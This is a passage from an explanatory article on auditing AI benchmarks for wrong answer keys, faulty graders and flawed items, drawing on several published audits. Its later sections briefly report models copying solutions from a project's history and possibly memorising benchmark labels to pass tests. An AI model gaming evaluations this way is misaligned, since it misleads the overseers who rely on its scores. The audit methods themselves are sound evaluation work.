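Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If both reviewers use the four invented labels in the proportions 25%, 20%, 15% and 40%, they would agree by chance on 28.5% of errors (0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.40²). If they actually agree on 96 of the 120 errors (80%), kappa is 0.72. The team should also check which labels the reviewers confuse. An error on a question about a tax rule that changed and now has an exception could fit two labels, so the team needs to specify in the definitions which one takes priority.

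A language model can also label the same answer inconsistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt for ErrorMap's analyst model and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25 pairs, the labels named different errors. Another 30 differed only in how specific they were, and the remaining 45 overlapped in meaning. Broad categories hide some of this variation, so the overall distribution of errors is probably more reliable than the label on any single answer.

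Comparing the errors with successes is the most important test, because a group of errors may be large only because the evaluation contains many questions of that kind. Of the invented model's 1,500 confident answers, 8% were marked wrong, including 30 that involved different units. If 375 of the 1,500 answers involved different units, the error rate for that group would also be 8%, and units would make no difference. If only 100 did, the group's error rate would be 30%, compared with 6.4% for the other 1,400 answers, even though the error log would be the same.

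*TRUE* (2026) goes further by editing the questions, adding a suspected source of failure to problems the model solved and removing it from problems the model got wrong. The hypothetical team could change 90 centimetres to 0.9 metres in the failed questions and do the reverse in the solved ones. If the errors appear and disappear with the units, the units probably cause them. Even a clear result on the original questions could partly reflect chance, because the team chose the group after seeing the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore requires a proposed group to be validated separately, on fresh questions.

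Even if a group of errors passes all these tests, the model may not be at fault, because a faulty grader or answer key can produce errors just as regularly. The 30 unit errors might include correct answers in centimetres that the grader rejected because the reference was in metres, and the 24 errors about changed rules might come from an outdated answer key. It is also unclear whether the model is at fault on the Tasmar question, since someone who asks what a drug contains may only want to know its active ingredient.

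## Using response data to find suspect items

Reviewers can check the reference answers behind 120 errors one by one, but with thousands of errors they need to know where to start. The models' answers can help, because an item with a wrong reference answer tends to produce an unusual pattern of successes and failures.

### How many logged errors come from wrong references

As a model improves, a growing share of its logged errors comes from the answer key. Let ρ be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, q the model's accuracy on the sound items, and d the chance that the model disagrees with a wrong reference. If the grader makes no mistakes of its own, the share of logged errors that come from wrong references is

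$$P(\text{wrong reference}\mid\text{logged error})=\frac{\rho d}{\rho d+(1-\rho)(1-q)}$$

Suppose that 5% of 2,000 items have a wrong reference and that the model always disagrees with it (d = 1). These items add 100 errors to the log, whatever the model's accuracy on the other items. A model with 80% accuracy on the other 1,900 items adds 380 errors of its own, so wrong references account for 21% of the log. At 97% accuracy, the model adds only 57 errors, and the share due to wrong references rises to 64%.

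| Accuracy on sound items (5% wrong references) | Share if the model always disagrees | Share if it disagrees half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 12% |
| 97% | 64% | 47% |
| 99% | 84% | 72% |

The last column matters because a model may make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or may have memorised the key from a copy online. Its answer then matches the wrong reference, and the grader records a false pass. If this happens half the time, 50 of the 100 wrong references will be missing from the log. If a model had memorised the entire key, its log would contain no wrong references, however many the benchmark had.

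The effect is stronger among confident errors. Suppose 5% of the references were wrong in both confidence bands of the invented evaluation, and the model always disagreed with them. These wrong references would account for 75 of the 120 confident errors (63%) but only 25 of the 200 less confident ones (13%), because the model makes few other mistakes when it is confident.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had four language models judge whether short texts were consistent with their sources, and averaged the models' probabilities over several prompts. Two of the researchers then reviewed every text where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either verdict. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two thirds of the time. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic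 nominee of 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled inconsistent with it.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The true gain may be smaller, because the reviewers checked only the disagreements. If the models and the original label were wrong in the same way, the wrong label stayed in the corrected set and the models' wrong answers counted as correct.

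The share of errors due to faulty items varies widely between evaluations. *KLEAR* (2026) attributes 342 of 5,808 wrong responses (6%) to defective questions, a category that includes ambiguous options and typing errors. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, faulty items accounted for 57% of the rejected answers that experts reviewed. A team therefore can't assume that most of its model's confident errors come from a faulty answer key just because the model is good.

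In 2021, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published confident learning, a method that finds wrong labels in classification datasets by looking for examples where a classifier confidently predicts a different class. The classifier is trained on part of the data and applied to the rest, so it never checks a label it was trained on. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives that class on examples with that label. If pictures labelled "dog" average 0.9 for "dog", a picture labelled "fox" becomes suspect when its probability of "dog" reaches 0.9. That same year, Northcutt and other colleagues audited ten widely used test sets and showed that label errors can change which model ranks higher. Confident learning needs a fixed list of classes, so it doesn't apply directly to open questions.

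### Comparing strong and weak models

A team with results from several models can start with the items that almost all of them fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of statistics exams in which researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions needed an image, referred to another question that the models had not seen, or were hard, so a low success rate alone isn't enough to tell a faulty item from a hard one.

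Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the pattern of successes as well as their number. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a test taker with ability θ answers item i correctly is

$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance changes with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, usually with the average model set at 0.

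| Item (invented example) | a | b | Weak model (θ = −1) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 12% |
| Suspect | −2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |

The strong model has the same 12% chance of passing the hard item and the suspect one, so only the weak model's results distinguish them. When strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the reference answer may contain a common mistake that the weak models also make. The same pattern can appear if weak models guess and sometimes match the wrong reference answer, while strong models consistently give the right answer.

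Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turn this into a simple test. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score, and show that this implies a version of the theory in which all items have the same positive discrimination. Greater ability then raises the chance of success on every item. If X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, success on any two items j and k must satisfy

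$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k)=\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(P_j(\theta),P_k(\theta)\bigr)\ge 0$$

An item that correlates negatively with the others in its benchmark may be flawed. One study ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the rest, and experts reviewed the 50 items with the lowest averages in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the reviewed items had real flaws.

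Some of the flaws were in the grader. For a school mathematics question with prices such as "$0.25", the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalised models for copying the question's notation. In another case, a safety prompt written in slang asked for a story about a "bird" who was a scheming entrepreneur. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored better than those that understood that the word meant a woman.

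A sound item can also correlate negatively with the other items if it tests a different skill. The correlations are noisy when few models have been tested or when the models are too similar, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### An audit of seven benchmarks

A later audit used item response theory on a larger scale. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. Four of their seven benchmarks ask a model to choose the best of several responses to a prompt, and the other three contain science and mathematics questions. They extended the two-parameter formula with a floor c and a ceiling u:

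$$P_i(\theta)=c_i+\frac{u_i-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

The floor is the success rate that very weak models approach, for example by guessing, and the ceiling is the rate that very strong ones approach. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with the ceiling at 0, which makes success fall towards zero as ability rises. An item is suspect if the second version fits the answers better, and items are ranked by the size of the difference.

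The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was defensible), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the top 200, excluding subjective items, 95% were mislabelled. But 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is about 550, compared with about 710 mislabelled or subjective items among those flagged, so the method seems to have missed around two in five of them overall.

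People could not review all 20,000 items, so these figures depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, based on other models' arguments for and against each reference. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 was often right but sometimes accepted a reference that was a matter of taste. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

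One of the wrong references had spread from one benchmark to another. The question is how far a hawk's prey travels along a curve as it falls, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned it into a multiple-choice item with 198.7 metres as the key, even though 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench, which tests models as graders, then copied the wrong key.

A much simpler method came close to the full one. It ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer, and 91.5% of its top 200 items were mislabelled. Counting disagreements from all models equally gave only 73.5%, so much of the benefit comes from knowing which models are strong. The full method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of its top 100 items were mislabelled. This fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven, at which point counting disagreements did slightly better.

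Correlations and fitted curves cannot help with an item that every model fails, because strong and weak models do equally badly on it. Land and Bikel set aside 27 such items, read them all, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five subjective.

The method also raises false alarms. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose reference answers Land and Bikel treated as correct because experts had written and checked them. On the six flagged questions, weak models answered almost at random while strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. Models from different companies often share errors of this kind, which look the same in the response data as a wrong reference answer. Some of the six reference answers may be wrong, but only a specialist could tell.

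The audit also compared how often models agreed with wrong labels. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score answers and supply the training signal for other models. Five behaved much like the rest, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the reference on 78% of the suspect items in the benchmarks that compare responses, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Its training data are not public, so Land and Bikel could not determine which. Unusual agreement with wrong labels can be a sign that a model's score, including its apparent lack of confident errors, may reflect memorisation.

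### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

When models do too well on a benchmark, its builders often keep only the examples that models still fail. This also keeps examples with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026) measured the effect on 50,000 ImageNet pictures that people had relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the pictures that one standard classifier failed, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 image classifiers failed. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a builder would want from a hard test.

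Guo links these shares with a formula that matches the one at the start of this section:

$$\text{share wrong among the failures}=\frac{\rho d}{f}$$

Here ρ is the share of all labels that are wrong, d is the share of wrongly labelled pictures that the classifiers fail, and f is the share of all pictures that they fail. For the 66 classifiers, f was 3.8%, so d was about 21%. Keeping only unanimous failures therefore produced a short list with many wrong labels, but it missed about four out of five of the wrong labels overall. Even a single classifier typically failed only 53% of the wrongly labelled pictures, close to the "half the time" column in the earlier table. Assuming that a model always disagrees with a wrong reference would therefore have been far off.

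Selecting items that models fail does not always raise the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a classifier failed, but people then selected the clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who labelled a sample of ImageNet-A for Guo found 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

Correcting the labels can also take points away from a model. On pictures from another hard set, ImageNet-Hard, the best classifier scored 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% when only objects actually in the picture counted as correct. The correction gave it credit for 26% of its errors but removed credit for 13% of its successes. A team that reviews only logged errors would miss these false passes.

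Language benchmarks may have the same problem. Humanity's Last Exam admitted only questions that leading models had failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Zhai and colleagues could verify only 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions without changes. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The admission rule probably isn't the only cause, since correct answer keys are also hard to write at this level.

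### Automated checks of multiple-choice items

Some defects are visible in an item's text, so a team can look for them before testing any model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses language models to run three checks on multiple-choice items. The first searches the web for a copy of the question. The second shows models only the options and asks them to pick an answer and guess the question. If they pick the right answer but guess the wrong question, the options probably give the answer away. The third applies 19 rules that educators use when writing exams, such as having only one correct answer and avoiding vague terms.

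In an audit of 12 benchmarks, the tool found 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA items online and found that every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules. Models averaged 75% accuracy on items that broke two or more rules and 84% on the others. Removing the flawed items moved some of the ten models by up to two places in the ranking.

An item can break a rule and still have a correct reference. For example, the option "none of the above" breaks a rule, but the item may be sound. Flags for several correct answers are more serious. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an atomic number changes. The reference is "zero", but the benchmark's builders added the option "does not change" to the original question. A model that confidently picks the added option is correct, but its answer is logged as an error.

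The checks make many mistakes. On exam questions written by educators, the best general model for the rule check, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people 86% of the time. Always answering "no flaw" would have agreed 93% of the time, because few of these questions broke any given rule. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) found the same problem in an earlier tool, which was 94.1% accurate, only slightly better than the 93.1% for never reporting a flaw. The paper recommends reporting how many real flaws a tool finds and how many of its flags are correct.

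They also describe a test on clinical pharmacology questions that flagged an item when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The test found 35% of the defective items, and 55% of its flags were correct, so changing every flagged key would have damaged many sound items.

Automatic repair is no safer. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite flawed TruthfulQA items, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had a new flaw. BenchMarker counted the flaws, so these figures include its errors.

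### From a ranking to a review queue

All of these methods can rank items for review, but an expert still has to decide whether each one is faulty. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method for choosing the order when the goal is a corrected score. The method predicts which labels experts would change and uses those predictions to select items. After each review, it updates a range for the corrected score. The statistical guarantee on this range holds whenever the reviewers stop, so they can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. In the paper's experiments, the method usually needed far fewer reviews than others with the same guarantee. It applies to labels from a fixed list, such as multiple-choice keys, but not to free-text answers.

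In the invented evaluation, the team should rank all 2,000 items, not just the 120 with confident errors, because other models' answers may be the only sign that the model matched a wrong reference. It should also review a random sample of the low-ranked items, since the audit of seven benchmarks suggests that many faulty items would be among them.

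## Deciding whether the model, the grader or the item was at fault

A reviewer with a queue of suspect cases can assign most of them by asking three questions in order.

1. Is the item well posed? A competent reader must be able to determine the intended answer from the question and its usual conventions. If not, the case is a benchmark error.
2. Is the reference answer right? If not, the case is also a benchmark error.
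3. Is the model's answer equivalent to the reference? If it is, the grader made the error. If it isn't, the model did.

The order matters because each question depends on the one before it. No reference answer can be right if the item has no determinate answer, and a reviewer can't judge the model by comparing its answer with a wrong reference.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues includes examples of an incomplete item, a wrong reference answer and a grading error. The first item asked for an electron's time of flight and offered 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gave no distance or timing data. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient, while the reference was 33. Another item asked for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reference was −√2. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and a reviewer could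 reject the reference without first finding the arithmetic error in its last line. A third item asked for the force between the ends of a polymer when they are close together. The grader gave the model's answer zero, although in that limit its formula matched the reference except for a minus sign, which the model used to show that the force was attractive.

Checking a reference answer sometimes requires checking the program that produced it. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model must apply written rules to a case. For a tax item in one of them, the form requires entering zero if a subtraction gives zero or less. The reference program instead carried −1,090 forward, which turned a bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Applying the rule correctly changed 27 of that benchmark's 300 tax references.

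Deciding whether an item is underspecified requires a clear standard, because almost any item omits something. Ansari and colleagues count an omission as a fault only if readers need the missing assumption and can't infer it. One item that was faulty by this standard asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common spin conventions it used. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

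A stricter standard can make the review useless. *EvolveNet* (2026) describes an automated audit of BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries. An early version rejected 60% of a sample that people had also audited, but systems solved the rejected items as often as the accepted ones. The researchers then loosened the criteria and stopped treating difficulty as a reason for rejection.

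Some cases have no clear verdict, so reviewers need a way to record that, such as the "uncertain" label that Zhai and colleagues used for Humanity's Last Exam. In another benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of test records that had identical inputs but conflicting labels. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels, but the conflict alone doesn't show which labels are wrong.

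Model errors are also harder to identify when the correct label is a matter of judgment. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts labelled Reddit posts and then settled their differences. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the final label on 46% of the posts the experts had first labelled differently and on 26% of the others. A model's disagreement with the final label is weaker evidence of an error when the experts also disagreed, even though that label may still be right.

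A single verdict per case can also obscure how well the model answered. Ansari and colleagues recorded a benchmark error whenever the item was defective, whether or not the model's answer was defensible. On one multiple-answer item about a quantum magnet, the reference answer was a and c, while the model chose a and b. After experts repaired the question, the correct answer was a, b and c. The case counts as a benchmark error, but the model's original answer should not count as correct. A separate field for the quality of the model's answer avoids this problem.

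### Judging the item before the model's answer

Reviewers should settle the first two questions before they see what the model wrote. A fluent solution can lead them to read an ambiguous item in whichever way makes that solution right. A reviewer who knows that a strong model failed an item also has a reason to look for a defect in the item.

For two of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had specialists outline their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. For the other four, physics PhD students worked from the question, the reference, the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions in these four benchmarks and gave the same verdict on 140 of them (71%). If they used the three verdicts in the same proportions as the final results, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. Both students could have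 followed the same AI review, so fully independent reviewers might have agreed less often.

Of the 56 disagreements, 34 were about whether the item or the grader was at fault, so they don't affect the number of model errors. The other 22 were about whether the model was at fault, which is a large number compared with the 12 cases in these four benchmarks that were finally classified as model errors. But even if all 22 were added to the 12, model errors would account for only 14% of the 250 cases.

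Other audits have kept the judgments more separate. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers formed their own view of each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before reading an automated analysis of it. The auditing system in *EvolveNet* had no access to the answers or scores of the systems under test.

Language models that review items may need similar protection. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that a model checks more leniently when it has already seen part of an audit. A team that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore start each case in a fresh context.

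Repaired items also need a blind check. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, fixed its defective items and then had an independent solver answer them without seeing the stored answers. If the solver's answer differs from the stored one, either the repair failed or the stored answer is wrong.

A team can also mix some answers that the grader passed in with the failures. Reviewers then can't assume that something went wrong in every case, and the team can use the same review to estimate false passes.

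### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported on six physics benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (a set of condensed matter theory problems). Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed problems in their own subfields.

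The table gives their verdicts and GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy before and after the corrections, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% (202) | 78.7% (116) |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% (100) | 90.2% (87) |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% (100) | 94.6% (74) |
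| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% (100) | 92.1% (82) |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% (70) | 87.5% (54) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% (50) | 87.2% (49) |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and only 6% were model errors. The most common type of error varied by benchmark. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics grade answers with rules, and most of their errors came from the grader. UGPhysics adds a language model as a second judge and had three grader errors.

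The total combines two kinds of review. For the first four benchmarks, reviewers looked only at questions GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, on up to five attempts for HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one attempt for the other two. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they had no scores for individual questions, so they reviewed every question in the chosen set. The 51 benchmark errors in those two benchmarks may include questions the model passed, and the reviewers could not count grader errors. The 250 rejected answers from the first four benchmarks are therefore a better basis for percentages. Of these, 57% were benchmark errors, 38% grader errors and 5% model errors.

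The scores before and after also cover different questions, because Ansari and colleagues removed defective items from the first four benchmarks instead of repairing them. This matters most for HLE-Physics, where GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 95 right answers on the original 202 questions and about 91 on the 116 that remained. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% entirely because there were fewer questions. On PHYBench, by contrast, the number of right answers rose from about 26 to 78, mostly because a better grader accepted answers that the old one had rejected.

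Removing defective items is legitimate, and Ansari and colleagues note that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly. But the HLE-Physics score now depends heavily on the verdicts on 86 questions. On 13 of the benchmark's questions, one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the model. If the audit had excluded all 13, but they were sound questions that the model always fails, the corrected score would be about 71%.

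CritPt's change is harder to interpret. Its official solutions are not public, so the reviewers derived their own for only 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 under the new marking before anyone changed a question, while its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the evaluation, though some may come from the choice of problems. Ansari and colleagues point to a separate audit by Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 CritPt questions and found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the new version.

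A team can avoid these problems by re-marking the same answers when only the grader or the reference changes. Xiao and Cai did this for 96 tax calculations in LegalBench, a set of legal tasks. LegalBench's scoring program deletes decimal points before it converts text to a number, so it treated a model's answer of $259,487.13 as about $26 million. Keeping the decimal point raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with no change to the questions, references or answers. If the question changes, the team needs new answers, because the model never saw the repaired version.

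### The errors that remained

After the corrections, Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at most once in four attempts. They describe three recurring patterns.

In the first kind of error, the model finds the right intermediate values but returns a different quantity from the one requested. One problem asked for the sum of three symmetry factors. All four attempts found the factors correctly (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals. In an optics problem, all four attempts used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

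The second pattern is overlooking a case that the question allows. All four attempts accepted the claim that a system is superconducting, but the question allowed the electrons' hopping strength to be zero, in which case the electrons can't move between sites and the system can't be superconducting.

The model also applies valid results to problems where they don't hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, every attempt used an argument about the fragments' centre of mass to work out where they would land. The argument requires the fragments' positions at a single moment, but they can land at different times. In another problem, three attempts took a minus sign from a published paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

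Models make similar errors in scientific programming. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that specified a non-standard form of an equation. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook form, but they followed the stated form when background notes repeated the equations next to where the code needed them.

Several of these errors appeared in every attempt, so a confidence score based on agreement among samples would have been high. The errors are also specific enough for a team to write new questions about, unlike a general label such as "weak at physics".

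### Two audits of coding benchmarks

In programming, the tests serve as the grader, and they often check for more than the task description requires. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source projects. A model receives the existing code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and its solution must pass hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

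OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed.
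- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered, but these were among the hardest for o3, so that rate does not apply to the full benchmark of 500 tasks. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

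OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter had examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to its code, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this process identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

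OpenAI sorted the defects into four types: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements the tests enforced, tests that checked too little, and prompts that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last type, where the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. The engineers' verdicts overlapped with 74% of the categories the agents assigned. That figure measures agreement about the type of defect, not about whether a task was broken.

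The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A weak test lets a faulty solution pass without an error message, so an agent has no failure to investigate, as it would with an overly strict test.

### Re-verifying whole benchmarks

Some teams have checked whole benchmarks instead of reviewing only the failures. Zhai and colleagues had domain experts judge each question and answer in Humanity's Last Exam, then had several models try each item eight times. They used the models' results only as a reason to look again, and did not take agreement among models as proof that a reference answer was correct. Two independent teams proposed repairs for each flawed item, and a final group of experts chose between the repairs or combined them.

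The corrections raised accuracy by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the changed items. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 33% to 43% overall and from 14% to 52% on the changed items. Among items that did not pass the first check, the reviewers left about two thirds of the physics questions as uncertain but judged over 92% of the mathematics questions valid. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers gave a verdict on all 98 of their HLE-Physics cases, so some of those verdicts may be less certain than they appear in the totals.

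Zhai and colleagues also compared models' stated confidence before and after repairing defective questions. Average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, on items with a faulty question, but barely changed on the full set. Models therefore seem somewhat less confident when a question is ambiguous or incomplete, although some of the rise may come from repairs that added useful information.

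A wrong reference answer can't lower confidence in the same way, because the model doesn't see it. Confident errors should therefore include a larger share of wrong references, and a smaller share of defective questions, than errors overall. The shift is too small for confidence alone to identify a faulty item, and the model will still answer many ambiguous questions with confidence above a threshold of 0.9.

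FutureHouse, an AI-for-science research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions in the same exam against published research and judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

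Hu and colleagues re-derived the answers to all 65 test problems in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming, and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused tests to reject correct solutions. One test required agreement to within 10⁻¹⁵, finer than ordinary computer arithmetic allows. Another depended on a particular sequence of random numbers, and a third accepted only one of two valid conventions, though the question did not specify which to use. Recognising 78% of these 192 defects required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

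SciCode divides each problem into steps and gives credit only if the code passes every step, so one bad test can make a model fail the whole problem. After the repairs, the accuracy of 12 models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. Hu and colleagues examined four of the models in detail and traced every newly passed step to a documented correction, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The models' ranking also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth on whole problems. Hu and colleagues did all the reviews themselves, and most scores come from a single run.

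### What a review of failures misses

Reviewing only failures exaggerates how common defects are in a benchmark. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about tutoring videos, experts changed or removed 4% of 300 randomly chosen items, but 13% of 60 items selected as risky. Most suspicious items may still be sound. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), which covers Islamic scholarship, used early model results to flag 462 questions, and experts corrected 112 (24%) and left the rest unchanged. The physics audit's 95% is therefore a poor guide to what another team will find.

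A random sample of items gives a fairer estimate of how many are flawed. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had three annotators judge samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks without considering any model's results. They found no severely flawed items in their sample from a human-translated benchmark, but none of the 250 items they sampled from a machine-translated one were valid. In a third benchmark, the answer marked correct for a question about countries was the Icelandic word for the bird turkey.

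The more serious problem is that reviewing only failures can raise a model's score but never lower it, because reviewers never see wrong answers that were marked correct. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reduced this bias by having reviewers check the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had.

False passes can be easy to produce. In one office task that Xiao and Cai examined, an AI agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. They wrote replies that gave the right total but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and the grader gave them full credit. Another grader allowed gaps of up to 24 hours in a schedule where the limit was supposed to be one hour.

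SWE-Bench Pro seems to contain many lenient tests. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks that used Claude to analyse the tests. It listed lenient tests among the most common faults. One task was to let people register without an email address, but every test supplied an address. In another, the tests required a faulty result that the project's developers later fixed, so they would fail a correct solution and pass a wrong one.

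OpenAI's figures imply that models passed many broken tasks. The highest pass rate it reports for SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, which leaves 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. Some of these passes could be wrong solutions that weak tests accepted, and others could come from models that already knew the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's history.

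Passing an unfair test can be a warning sign. On the older SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that its description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was added in a particular version of the software. Such solutions may be correct, but they are poor evidence that the model can solve a new problem of the same kind.

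Lenient tests are not common in every benchmark. Hu and colleagues examined every SciCode problem, whether or not models passed it, and found only eight defects that made tests too lenient. A wrong solution is probably less likely to pass when tests compare its numerical output with a precise reference than when they check a few features of a larger program. A team can't know in advance whether lenient tests are common in its benchmark, so it has to check a sample of the passing solutions.

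### A corrected error rate

Suppose reviewers apply this procedure to all 120 confident errors in the invented evaluation.

| Group (invented example) | Errors | Benchmark | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in different units | 30 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Rules that have changed | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Questions with an exception or negation | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Ungrouped | 48 | 23 | 2 | 23 |
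| Total | 120 | 50 | 22 | 48 |

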